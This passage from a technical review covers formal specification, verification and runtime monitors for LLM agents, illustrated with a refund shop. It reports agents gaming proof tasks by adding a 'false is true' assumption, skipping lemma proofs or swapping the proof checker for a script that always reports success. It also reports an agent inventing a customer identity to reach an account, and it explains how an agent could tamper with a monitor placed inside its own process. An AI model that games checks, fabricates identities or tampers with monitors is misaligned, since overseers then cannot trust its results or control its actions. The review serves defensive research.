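The restricted agent's perfect record was guaranteed, because the same keyword test unlocked the tools and counted the violations. That test would also accept "yes, but not that one", so a button would be safer. The ordinary agent's violations are the more useful finding. In one set of runs, it committed violations in 13 tasks, and eight of those still got full marks because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

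When there are several agents, the harness also has to coordinate their steps. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) derives each agent's program from a single description of the whole workflow. Each decision belongs to one agent, and the derived programs send extra messages to tell the other agents what it decided. Without such a message, an agent might wait for a review that another agent has decided to skip. Bollig and colleagues proved that programs derived this way cannot deadlock, and checked the proof in Lean. The proof does not cover whether the agents do the task well.

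Strict enforcement can leave agents stuck when something unexpected happens, as the mediator in *TraceFix* did. The protocol therefore needs steps for failures, such as giving up a lock and passing the request to a person. For the refund workers, the harness could refuse the ledger lock to any worker that does not yet hold the order lock, and leave other choices to the language model. A worker could still stop responding while it held a lock, so the harness would need a time limit. Once the limit passed, the harness would have to block that worker from paying before it released the lock, because otherwise two workers could pay at once. If the worker had already sent a payment, the harness would have to check whether it succeeded before letting anyone else act on the order.

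## Writing specifications with language models and checking that they are right

In *TraceFix*, a language model wrote the protocols, but people chose the safety properties that the model checker tested them against. A language model can now also draft a shop's own rules, along with a proof that the software obeys them. Such proofs have become much easier to produce, but the drafted rules still need checking, because a proof checker accepts any valid proof, even of the wrong statement.

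### Proofs in weeks

In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each test starts from a chosen entry point in a library. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorem prover Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proofs.

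The guarantee applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V processors, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux, and it covers only the chosen entry points. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, so an image decoder that turned every photo upside down would satisfy the theorem. Claude patched bugs along the way, and EconoTimes mentions further targets that Claude could not prove.

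The specification took little work in this case, because "no crash" means the same thing for every library and the existing tests supplied the entry points. Nearly all the effort went into the proofs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts their length at a billion lines of Rocq. They are about 5,000 times as long as the seL4 proof, even though that proof covered everything the kernel's operations do, not only crashes.

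Other large proofs appeared around the same time. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a team of agents that completed a Lean proof of the theorem in just under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens (word fragments). *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, a far more widely used processor family than RISC-V. That project used language models guided by human experts.

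Proving properties of distributed system designs is still difficult. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a TLA+ specification and a property to prove, and the agents had to find the necessary invariants themselves. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties. With the same tools, agents also proved properties of several database logging protocols that people had specified and model checked but never proved.

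Formalising code can find bugs even without a complete proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on timing. A developer can confirm such a bug in the code itself, even if the formal version is inaccurate. But when the model finds no bugs, the result is only as reliable as the formal version, which may have left a bug out.

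### Valid specifications with the wrong content

The benchmark SysMoBench tests how well language models can write TLA+ specifications of real systems. Tolmach and Klaus report that specifications from leading models scored near 100% on syntax but only around 46% on conformance to the code. When asked to specify how the database Etcd uses Raft, an algorithm that keeps copies of data on several servers consistent, Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. A specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other programs, kept old votes during an election, while the real code overwrites them.

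Similar errors occur in mathematics, where the original statement is usually precise. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean can check that a translation is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. The paper therefore counted a translation as acceptable only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The most successful system was an agent running GPT-5.2 that could search for material and read Lean's error messages. It got 198 statements (87.2%) to compile, but only 131 (57.7%) were acceptable. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong. Most of the tools' improvement to the compile rate came from Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional statements that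 compiled were not acceptable.

Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% from each, compared with 21% of the translations it wrote itself without tools. A further review classified only 4 of the 54 rejected translations as real errors and attributed most of the other rejections to errors by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so the review may slightly favour it. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of small programs. CLEVER's own formal comparison also accepted 81.3%.

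Mistranslations of short, precise statements therefore seem to be getting rare. But etcd is much larger than a textbook theorem, and the refund shop's prose rules leave several cases undecided. Better translation would not determine what the shop wants in those cases.

### Translations that hide mistakes

Anyone who uses a specification to find errors needs a translation that preserves those errors. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight systems preserve errors when they translate mathematical reasoning into Lean. The researchers took steps that people had marked as valid, altered each one to make it false, and had the systems translate both versions. A faithful translation of a false step must also be false, so if a prover could prove the translation, the system had changed the step's meaning. The researchers call this silent correction.

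One valid step stated that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The researchers changed 45 to 51. Kimina, a model trained for such translations, produced a Lean statement equivalent to this:

```
for every natural number x:   if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number satisfies the premise, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. An "if" statement whose premise is never true is called vacuous, and it counts as true whatever follows the premise, so a prover can prove this one. Kimina had properly allowed *x* to be any real number when it translated the correct version.

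All four specialised systems (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun-Formaliser) silently corrected false steps at high rates, and the ones that translated valid steps best did so most often. Four general models (GPT-5.2, Qwen Plus, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did so significantly less often.

*LeanSide* (2026) found the same tendency in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a small mistake by the student, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, prevented the Lean statement from compiling. The system kept revising the statement until it compiled, and so removed the mistake, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

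Faulty code can mislead a model too. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini wrote for incorrect programs. Some would have let the faulty program pass verification, more often because the model had copied the program's fault into the specification than because the specification was merely too weak. In two groups of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 and 21 specifications that copied the fault, compared with 12 and 13 that were too weak. The refund shop should therefore have the model write rules from the refund policy without showing it the refund tool's code.

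A model that reviews its own specifications catches only some of these errors. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), gpt5.3-codex wrote specifications of programming-contest problems for Verus, a verification tool for the language Rust. Of the 527 that compiled, 191 gave a wrong answer on at least one test case. The same model, acting as judge, approved 49 of those 191.

### Agents that change the theorem

An agent rewarded for finishing a proof can also succeed by making the theorem easier. In one run that Cheng, Tang and colleagues describe, an agent had to prove that ZooKeeper's servers always agree. It added an assumption that amounted to "false is true", from which every statement follows. Another agent relied on a lemma whose proof it had omitted. In a third case, an agent replaced the proof checker with a script that reported success without checking anything.

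The team's software now prevents all three. The agent cannot change the files that contain the specification and the theorem, and it may not add assumptions. Every lemma the theorem depends on must have its own proof. The final check runs in a fresh environment with the original tools, and only the agent's proof file carries over.

The Fermat project had a similar safeguard. A program compared the theorem the agents proved with the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and Anthropic reports that the two matched. Such safeguards need a trusted statement to start from, and a business rarely has one for its own rules.

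### Specula

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, made the most developed attempt so far to have agents write and correct specifications of real code without human help. Members of the team had earlier tested language models on this task, as they recounted in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?* Specula works in four stages:

1. Agents read the code, its documents, tests and bug reports, and write invariants. They must give evidence for each one.
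2. They write a TLA+ model of the code, keeping only the details that could affect the invariants.
3. They add recording instructions to the real system, run it, and check that the model allows every recorded run.
4. The model checker TLC searches the model for violations. For each one, the agents try to write a test that makes the real code fail in the same way.

A model that allows every behavior matches every recording, so Specula also checks each repaired model against the invariants. In one case, the agents modeled the version of Raft in the storage system Kudu, and their model did not match a recording. An agent repaired it by letting a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. The repaired model matched the recording, but TLC found that a delayed message could now erase an entry that the servers had already committed. The correct repair was to overwrite entries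 only when they conflicted with the new ones.

The team ran Specula on 48 systems, using Claude Opus 4.8 in its standard setup. It found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The total includes only bugs that the agents reproduced in the real code, so an inaccurate model could not inflate it. The team reported 89 bugs to the developers, who have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in one of the GCC compiler's libraries since 2021. Full runs took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours, whereas some of the same researchers had earlier spent months writing comparable specifications by hand.

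A run that finds no bugs is weaker evidence, because agents also chose the invariants. For example, the database MongoDB uses a variant of Raft. Raft normally requires a committed entry to be in permanent storage on a majority of servers. For speed, MongoDB can be set to report an entry as committed once a majority hold it in memory. The agents found this change in the project's history, concluded, apparently correctly, that it was deliberate, and wrote a weaker invariant. But if developers had made such a change by mistake, agents reasoning the same way could turn the mistake into a requirement, and only somebody who knows what the system is for could tell that it was a mistake.

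### Checking a refund rule

A team can check a specification with five steps drawn from these studies. Each step addresses an error that occurred in them, but nobody has tested the five together.

1. Look for premises that nothing satisfies.
2. Break the system on purpose and see whether the checker reports a violation.
3. Try examples of runs that the rule should allow and runs that it should forbid.
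4. Compare the model with recorded runs of the real system.
5. Have a person review the statement, not the proof.

Suppose the refund shop asks a language model to formalise its third rule, that a refund above 200 dollars needs a human's approval before the money moves. The language model returns this description of a single request:

```
State:      amount: 50 or 250
            status: pending or closed
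            approved: yes or no
            sent: yes or no
Start:      amount has either value, status = pending,
            approved = no, sent = no
Approve:    if status = pending, approved becomes yes
Pay:        if status = pending and (amount ≤ 200 or approved = yes),
            sent becomes yes and status becomes closed
Rule:       if amount > 200 and status = pending and sent = yes,
            then approved = yes
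```

On a quick reading, the rule looks right. It seems to mean that no large refund may go out on a pending request unless somebody has approved it. A model checker reports no violation in any of the seven reachable states:

| Amount | Status | Approved | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | pending | no | no |
| 50 | pending | yes | no |
| 50 | closed | no | yes |
| 50 | closed | yes | yes |
| 250 | pending | no | no |
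| 250 | pending | yes | no |
| 250 | closed | yes | yes |

**Premises.** To check whether the premise is ever true, the shop can give the checker a temporary invariant: "no request has amount > 200, status = pending and sent = yes". If the premise can be true, the checker should return a counterexample. Here it finds none, because `Pay` closes the request in the same step that sends the money, so no row is both pending and sent. The rule is therefore true but empty, like Kimina's statement about 3ˣ.

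**Breaking the system.** The shop deletes the approval condition from `Pay`, so that any pending request can be paid. The model can now reach an eighth state, in which 250 dollars have gone out without approval. The checker still reports no violation, which confirms that the rule protects nothing. The repair is to remove the status from the premise:

```
Rule:       if amount > 200 and sent = yes, then approved = yes
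```

With this version, the checker finds a one-step counterexample in the broken model and none in the original.

Breaking the system also exposes rules that the search for empty premises misses. A language model might have ended the rule with "then approved = yes or status = closed". Its premise is true in the last row of the table, so the rule passes the first check. But paying always closes the request, so the conclusion can never be false. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example, the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum. In the correct version, there is some point *x* where the function's value is at least as high as at every point *y*. If a translator puts *y* first, the statement becomes "for every *y* there is some *x* whose value is at least as high", which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself.

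Each condition is worth deleting separately. If the shop restores the approval condition and deletes `status = pending` from `Pay`, the reachable states do not change, because `sent` records only whether money has moved, so this model cannot represent a second payment. To check the rule of one refund per order, the shop needs a model that counts payments.

**Examples.** The shop next writes down some short runs and decides what the answer should be for each:

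| Run | Should the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Pay 200 dollars without approval | Yes |
| Pay 201 dollars without approval | No |
| Approve 250 dollars, then pay 250 | Yes |
| Pay 250 dollars, then approve | No |
| Approve 250 dollars, then pay 300 | No |

The 201-dollar example matters because the model contains only the amounts 50 and 250. If the language model had written "amount ≥ 250" instead of "amount > 200", the rule would have passed both earlier checks. The last example cannot be expressed in the model because `approved` is just yes or no. The model relies on the harness to match the approval to the amount. The shop should either add the approved amount to the model or test that part of the harness separately.

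A language model can suggest runs for such a list, but a person should decide the answers. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that wrote tests and answer keys in one attempt, without reasoning first. The most common error was leaving out acceptable answers, which reviewers find hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to question. The models chose their test inputs well, and the tests caught 94% of wrong solutions after the researchers replaced the wrong expected results with the output of a reference program. Letting the models reason first closed the gap on an algorithmic task with a compact rule, but refund policies often have no such rule.

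The shop then takes past refunds from its logs and checks that the model allows each sequence of steps. The textbook version of Raft should have failed this check as a model of Etcd. Suppose one log shows a request that closed after payment and reopened when the customer complained that the money had not arrived. The model has no step that reopens a request, so it does not match the log. When the shop adds that step, the model shows that a paid request can become pending again and `Pay` can send the money a second time.

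**Human review.** Finally, someone responsible for the refund policy reads the rule and the description of the system. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that setting each Lean theorem beside its English version made review significantly easier, while the proofs needed little human attention. The company found the "trusted base", the part people have to get right themselves, harder to write than the proofs. The shop could have a language model translate the formal rule back into English for the reviewer, but this is not a complete safeguard. In three of the cases *LeanSide* records, the system made translation errors in both directions.

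The reviewer should also look for missing requirements. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. According to the excerpt quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. The fuzzing did find two other bugs. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proof assumed to be correct.

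Keles therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved and the parts they still trust, rather than call software "formally verified". After these checks, the shop should not claim to have a verified refund agent, but it could say that, in a model of a single request, no refund above 200 dollars goes out without approval, provided the harness matches each approval to the right order and amount.

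## Tying the specification to the running system

A proof about a model applies to the deployed system only if somebody has connected the two. Suppose the refund shop has checked its corrected approval rule and found no violation in the model, but a programmer then types the limit into the harness as 2,000 dollars instead of 200. Agents can now refund 1,500 dollars without approval, and the checker still reports no violation because the model has not changed.

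### From the model to the code

The most direct approach is to generate the code from the model, as engineers did with the B method for the Paris metro. Nobody can mistype the limit, because the translator copies it from the model. But the translator has to be correct, and the generated code still depends on hand-written parts, which in the shop would include the database software and the payment service.

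A second way is to prove refinement, which means that everything the code can do corresponds to something the model allows. The proof needs a mapping *f* from each state of the code to a state of the model. The code must start in a state that maps to one of the model's starting states. Then, for every step of the code from a state *s* to a state *t*, one of two things must hold:

```
f(s) → f(t) is a step of the model,   or   f(s) = f(t)
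```

The second option covers internal steps that the model leaves out. If the condition always holds, every run of the code maps to a run of the model, so the model's invariants carry over to the code.

Suppose the model pays a refund and marks the order as refunded in a single step, while the code does this in two:

| Point in the code | Payments | Order marked as refunded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refund | 0 | no |
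| After calling the payment service | 1 | no |
| After writing to the database | 1 | yes |

The middle row matches no state of the model, so the proof fails under the obvious mapping. The mismatch is a real bug, because if the program crashes at that point, the order looks unpaid and a retry pays the customer again. The seL4 proof had to rule out such mismatches throughout a kernel, which took about 20 person-years.

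Testing the code against the model takes less work. For ShardStore, part of Amazon's S3 storage service, engineers wrote specifications of correct behaviour and checked the code against them on many generated inputs. According to Brooker and Desai, the tests steered towards code that earlier inputs had not reached, simulated hardware failures, and automatically shortened each counterexample to make it understandable. Amazon also runs distributed systems in a simulator that controls timing and message order. The shop could use such a simulator to replay the case in which a payment succeeds but the reply gets lost. Failures like this deserve particular attention because Yuan and colleagues (2014), cited by Brooker and Desai, found that 92% of catastrophic failures in the distributed systems they examined came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

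These checks all happen before release, but in 2023 Amazon's P team built PObserve, which also checks systems in production. It takes structured logs from a running system and checks afterwards whether the P specification allows the recorded behaviour. Engineers do not have to translate the production code, usually Rust or Java, into P. Brooker and Desai say that using a specification in production as well makes it much more valuable, though they do not report how many faults PObserve has found.

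A log check relies on an accurate log, so if the refund tool pays a customer without recording it, the checker will find nothing wrong. It also reports a double refund only after the money has gone. However, it does not slow the service down, and a false alarm takes an engineer's time without delaying a customer's refund.

The remaining option is to check each action before it happens and block those that break a rule.

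| Method | What it covers | When it reveals a problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the code | Every run of the generated part | The translator prevents mismatches, if it is correct | The hand-written code around it |
| Proving refinement | Every run of the code | Before release | A great deal of work, some of it repeated after each change |
| Testing against the model | The runs that engineers try | Before release | Rare runs |
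| Checking logs | Every run in the logs | After the action | It cannot prevent harm |
| Blocking live | Every action that passes through the monitor | Before the action | It can stop legitimate work |

For an agent, the first three methods can show that the harness works as designed, but not that the language model will choose well, because nobody has a specification of the model's behaviour to check it against. Most research on enforcing rules for agents therefore concerns live monitors.

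### A monitor for one rule

The shop wants agents to look up an order before refunding it, so that they see what the customer bought. In the notation for rules about whole runs, with lookup(*o*) true at an action that successfully looks up order *o*, this becomes:

```
for every order o:
    ( not refund(o) U lookup(o) )   or   G ( not refund(o) )
```

In words, either there is no refund of the order until a lookup of it, or there is never a refund of it. An automaton with three states per order can check this:

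| Current state | After a lookup | After a refund |
|---|---|---|
| New | Seen | Broken |
| Seen | Seen | Seen |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

Every order starts in the state New, and other events change nothing. Now suppose an agent handles a request about order 17, and then swaps the digits:

| Event | Order 17 | Order 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | New | New |
| 1. Look up order 17 | Seen | New |
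| 2. Email the customer | Seen | New |
| 3. Refund order 17 | Seen | New |
| 4. Refund order 71 | Seen | Broken |
| 5. Look up order 71 | Seen | Broken |

A log checker reports event 4. The lookup at event 5 comes too late to repair the violation.

A live monitor runs the same automaton, but computes the next state before each action takes effect. When the agent requests the refund at event 4, the next state would be Broken, so the monitor refuses and order 71 stays New. The lookup at event 5 then moves the order to Seen, and if the agent requests the refund again, the monitor allows it. The run now obeys the rule, although the customer never asked for a refund on order 71. To prevent that, the shop needs another rule, such as one requiring that the order belong to the logged-in customer.

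### Where the monitor has to sit

The monitor works only if every refund has to pass through it and the agent cannot change it:

```
   agent's side                  |   shop's side
                                 |
   language model --> harness ---|--> monitor --> tools --> payment service
   files and scripts             |    rules, order states, payment password
```

The shop should run the monitor as a separate process, under an account that the agent's programs cannot use. The payment password, the rules and the stored states must stay on the shop's side. An agent that could edit the table of states could change order 71 from New to Seen.

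The monitor should also get its events from the tools. If it accepted the agent's claim to have looked up an order, a false claim would unlock the refund. It has to keep its table in permanent storage, because otherwise a restart would reset every Seen order to New. If the monitor stops working, the tool should refuse refunds until somebody repairs it.

Many research systems place the monitor closer to the agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) attaches its monitor to the main loop of LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The monitor can intervene before an action, after an action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. Developers do not have to change the agent's own logic. But if one of the agent's tools runs arbitrary Python inside the same process, that code could in principle alter the monitor.

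### Monitors built for agents

An AgentSpec rule names an event, a condition and a response. The shop's rule might look like this:

```
rule @lookup_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check   !looked_up_same_order
enforce stop
end
```

A developer writes the condition `looked_up_same_order` as a short Python function that checks the run so far. The rule stops the agent, but it could instead have the system ask a person, carry out a fixed action, or tell the language model to reconsider.

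Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on programming agents, simulated household robots and self-driving cars. The rules caught more than 90% of the programming agents' risky code. The household robots carried out none of the hazardous instructions, whereas without rules they had carried out up to 79% of them in some categories. The cars obeyed the law in all eight driving scenarios. Success on harmless household tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a condition took less than three milliseconds on average.

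People had written the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so these results are weak evidence of how well such rules handle dangers that nobody anticipated. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of risky code in new cases and kept the car within the law in five of the eight scenarios. One of o1's household rules banned all pouring, which also stopped the agent from watering a plant.

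*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, together with preconditions and postconditions. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets them, and the language model revises the function if the proof fails. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks each of the agent's actions. The proof does not show that the conditions express the intended rule, so a person has to confirm that. It also does not guarantee that the function receives correct inputs, because another language model extracts them from the agent's text while the agent runs. If that model read 250 dollars as 25, the verified function would wrongly approve the refund. The refund shop can avoid this error by taking the amount directly from the tool call.

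In tests with four kinds of attack on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. Asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy also stopped every attack, so VeriGuard's perfect score can't be attributed to its proof. However, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard and only 40.2% with the simpler check. Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models can already detect violations like these, and that the harder problem is how to intervene.

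Other monitors try to predict violations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household agent is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often the agent moves from one situation to another. The monitor then calculates the probability that the agent, starting from its present situation, will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. AgentGuard uses a similar model but keeps updating it while the agent runs, according to Dantas and colleagues.

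With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard's warnings reduced the share of unsafe household runs from 40.63% to 14.07%. The warnings are only text added to the prompt, so the agent can ignore them. The method can provide a statistical guarantee about its estimates, but for household tasks this would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. The evaluation used 30 per task, so its estimates lack that guarantee.

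A monitor may also depend on detectors that make mistakes, such as a program that looks for personal data in emails. Suppose the shop uses two detectors, each of which misses 5% of leaks. Both would miss the same leak 0.25% of the time if their errors were independent, but up to 5% of the time if they tend to miss the same leaks. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper limits on the chance of a violation that hold however the errors are related. Their method balanced security and useful work better than earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

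### Safe success rate

A monitor that refuses every action would prevent all violations, so the share of unsafe actions it blocks is a poor measure on its own. Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate as their main measure of enforcement:

```
                        tasks completed correctly with no rule broken
safe success rate  =   -----------------------------------------------

all tasks
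```

In an invented example, a shop's agent handles 100 refund requests. Without a monitor, the agent completes 70 of them but breaks a rule in 25 of those 70. The shop then adds a monitor, which intervenes in 20 of the 25 unsafe runs. The agent finds a permitted way to finish five of those 20 and gives up on the other 15. The monitor also wrongly blocks three safe runs.

| Result | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
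|---|---|---|
| Completed, no rule broken | 45 | 45 − 3 + 5 = 47 |
| Completed, rule broken | 25 | 5 |
| Not completed | 30 | 30 + 15 + 3 = 48 |
| Safe success rate | 45% | 47% |

The monitor stopped 80% of the unsafe runs, but the safe success rate rose by only two percentage points. If the agent had recovered in 15 of the 20 blocked runs instead of five, the rate would have been 57%.

The rate is not enough on its own either, because it counts a refused refund and a fraudulent one as equally bad. The shop would probably be pleased that unsafe refunds fell from 25 to 5, even if its staff had to handle 18 more requests.

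### The 94% result

The best-known evidence about the cost of blocking comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*. It is the study in which software blocked 94% of unsafe actions and agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call it the most consequential result in their review and summarise it as "Enforcement reduces SSR", their abbreviation for the safe success rate. The study's own figures do not support that summary:

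| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents completed almost no tasks safely even without a verifier. Adding one left the safe success rate unchanged or raised it only slightly, so the verifier's blocking did not cause the low rate.

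The verifier was also much weaker than the monitors described above. It was the same small language model as the agent, prompted with the rules. If it rejected three versions of an action in a row, the system carried out the third anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs. The 94% figure applies to one model on the retail tasks. It probably covers a narrower set of violations than the final audit, because the audit found a violation in nearly all the retail tasks that this model completed under the verifier.

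Most of those violations involved identifiers that the agent had not obtained from the shop's records. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the test system accepted this, and the agent gained access to an account. The shop's lookup rule would not have prevented this, because the agent did perform a lookup before going further.

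Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. This check needs no language model and would stop an agent from inventing an order number. But it would not be enough in the John Doe case, where the invented name produced a real account. There, the harness should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the agent.

### How blocking loses tasks

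Two of the other studies show a real loss, and its size depends heavily on how the monitor responds. The outcome in the table is unsafe runs for ProbGuard but successful attacks for VeriGuard, so the two systems cannot be compared.

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard: no monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| ProbGuard: stop the run | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ProbGuard: warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |
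| VeriGuard: no defence | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| VeriGuard: block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| VeriGuard: ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| VeriGuard: stop the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Without a monitor, ProbGuard's two figures add up to 100%, so "completed" seems to mean completed safely. If so, stopping the run cut the safe success rate from 59% to 10%. Warnings preserved much more of it. (The review gives a completion rate of 80.4% with warnings. The actual rate was 47.7%, which is 80.4% of the rate without a monitor.)

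False alarms cause part of the loss. In ProbGuard's driving tests, a threshold of 30% produced no false alarms, but at 50% the monitor flagged three-quarters of the safe scenarios. At 70% it flagged all of them, so a monitor that stops every flagged run would have stopped every safe run.

Agents also recover badly from a refusal. In the runs where Sah and colleagues' verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the reason was the same each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped. Dantas and colleagues suggest that refusals are rare in the models' training data, so each one puts an agent in a situation its training rarely covered. Its mistakes could then multiply over a long task. They present this as an untested hypothesis.

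But rejections may do less damage than they appear to. Among the runs that Sah and colleagues monitored, agents succeeded in 18.7% of those with a rejection and no tool error, compared with 21.3% of those with neither and 7.7% of those with both. These groups may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a rejection, but it suggests fixing ordinary tool errors along with the monitor. With the extra checking, agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

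VeriGuard works best when it blocks only the forbidden tool call, tells the agent which rule it broke and asks for a new plan. Attacks still fail because the block does not depend on the agent's cooperation. For order 71, the shop's monitor could tell the agent that it has not looked up the order and should confirm the number with the customer. A bare refusal would not give the agent a useful next step, so it might guess again.

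A system can also find a permitted action itself. Kamath and colleagues built one for retail and airline agents that uses an SMT solver while the language model is writing a tool call, and steers the model towards a call that obeys the rules. Dantas and colleagues report that compliance rose to 100% for both models tested, and that GPT-5 also completed more tasks, 70.6% compared with 66.1%. In that study, at least, enforcement did not reduce task completion.

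### How the review grades this evidence

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026. They graded the evidence for nine main claims from the 38 studies they reviewed using GRADE, a scale developed for medical research that runs from High through Moderate and Low to Very Low. They start each claim at High and lower it one level for each of four possible weaknesses: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, unrealistic test conditions, and too little data. Very Low means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. A monitor may still work well even if the evidence for its exact success rate is Very Low.

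Seven of the nine claims are rated Very Low, including all those about monitoring and enforcement. The claim based on *The Verifier Tax* was downgraded three levels because it rests on one study that used one benchmark and, according to the review, gave no confidence intervals for its main figures. The evidence for ProbGuard comes from one study in two domains. The two claims rated Moderate are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually produce grammatically valid logical formulas.

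These grades are fairly generous. Under GRADE, studies without random assignment normally start at Low, and the reviewers advise anyone who prefers that standard to read every rating one level lower. Each grade also depends on the reviewers having stated the claim correctly, and they misstated the effect of enforcement on safe success.

The collection of studies also has gaps. One person did the original screening. When the team repeated the search in September, it found only 13 of the original 38 studies, plus ten suitable ones, including AgentGuard, that the first search had missed although they were already available. To raise the ratings, the reviewers want several laboratories to run the same tasks independently, repeat each run, publish confidence intervals, and use tools like those of a real business.

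## Where specification fails

A checker can expose a vacuous rule, and a shop can measure how many tasks fail because of its monitor. Other failures remain even when the proof is valid, the code matches the model and every refund passes through the monitor. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) traces them to a requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, and a model gap, between the real world and the conditions that the proof assumes. A proof shows only that the code meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions, so it cannot close either gap.

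Both gaps can close when the problem is small enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The whole requirement is that the output equals (*x* + *y*) mod 256, and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs. Even then, anyone who cares about the circuit's power consumption needs another requirement. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed for an agent that deals with customers, which works in a far more open setting.

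### Requirements without an agreed definition

Two managers can agree that refunds should go only to customers who deserve them, and then disagree about a customer who broke a chair while assembling it. People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state the rule behind their judgement. The shop might therefore try to work out the rule from its past decisions:

| Days since delivery | Item opened | Decision |
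|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | refund |
| 20 | no | refund |
| 45 | yes | refuse |
| 60 | yes | refuse |

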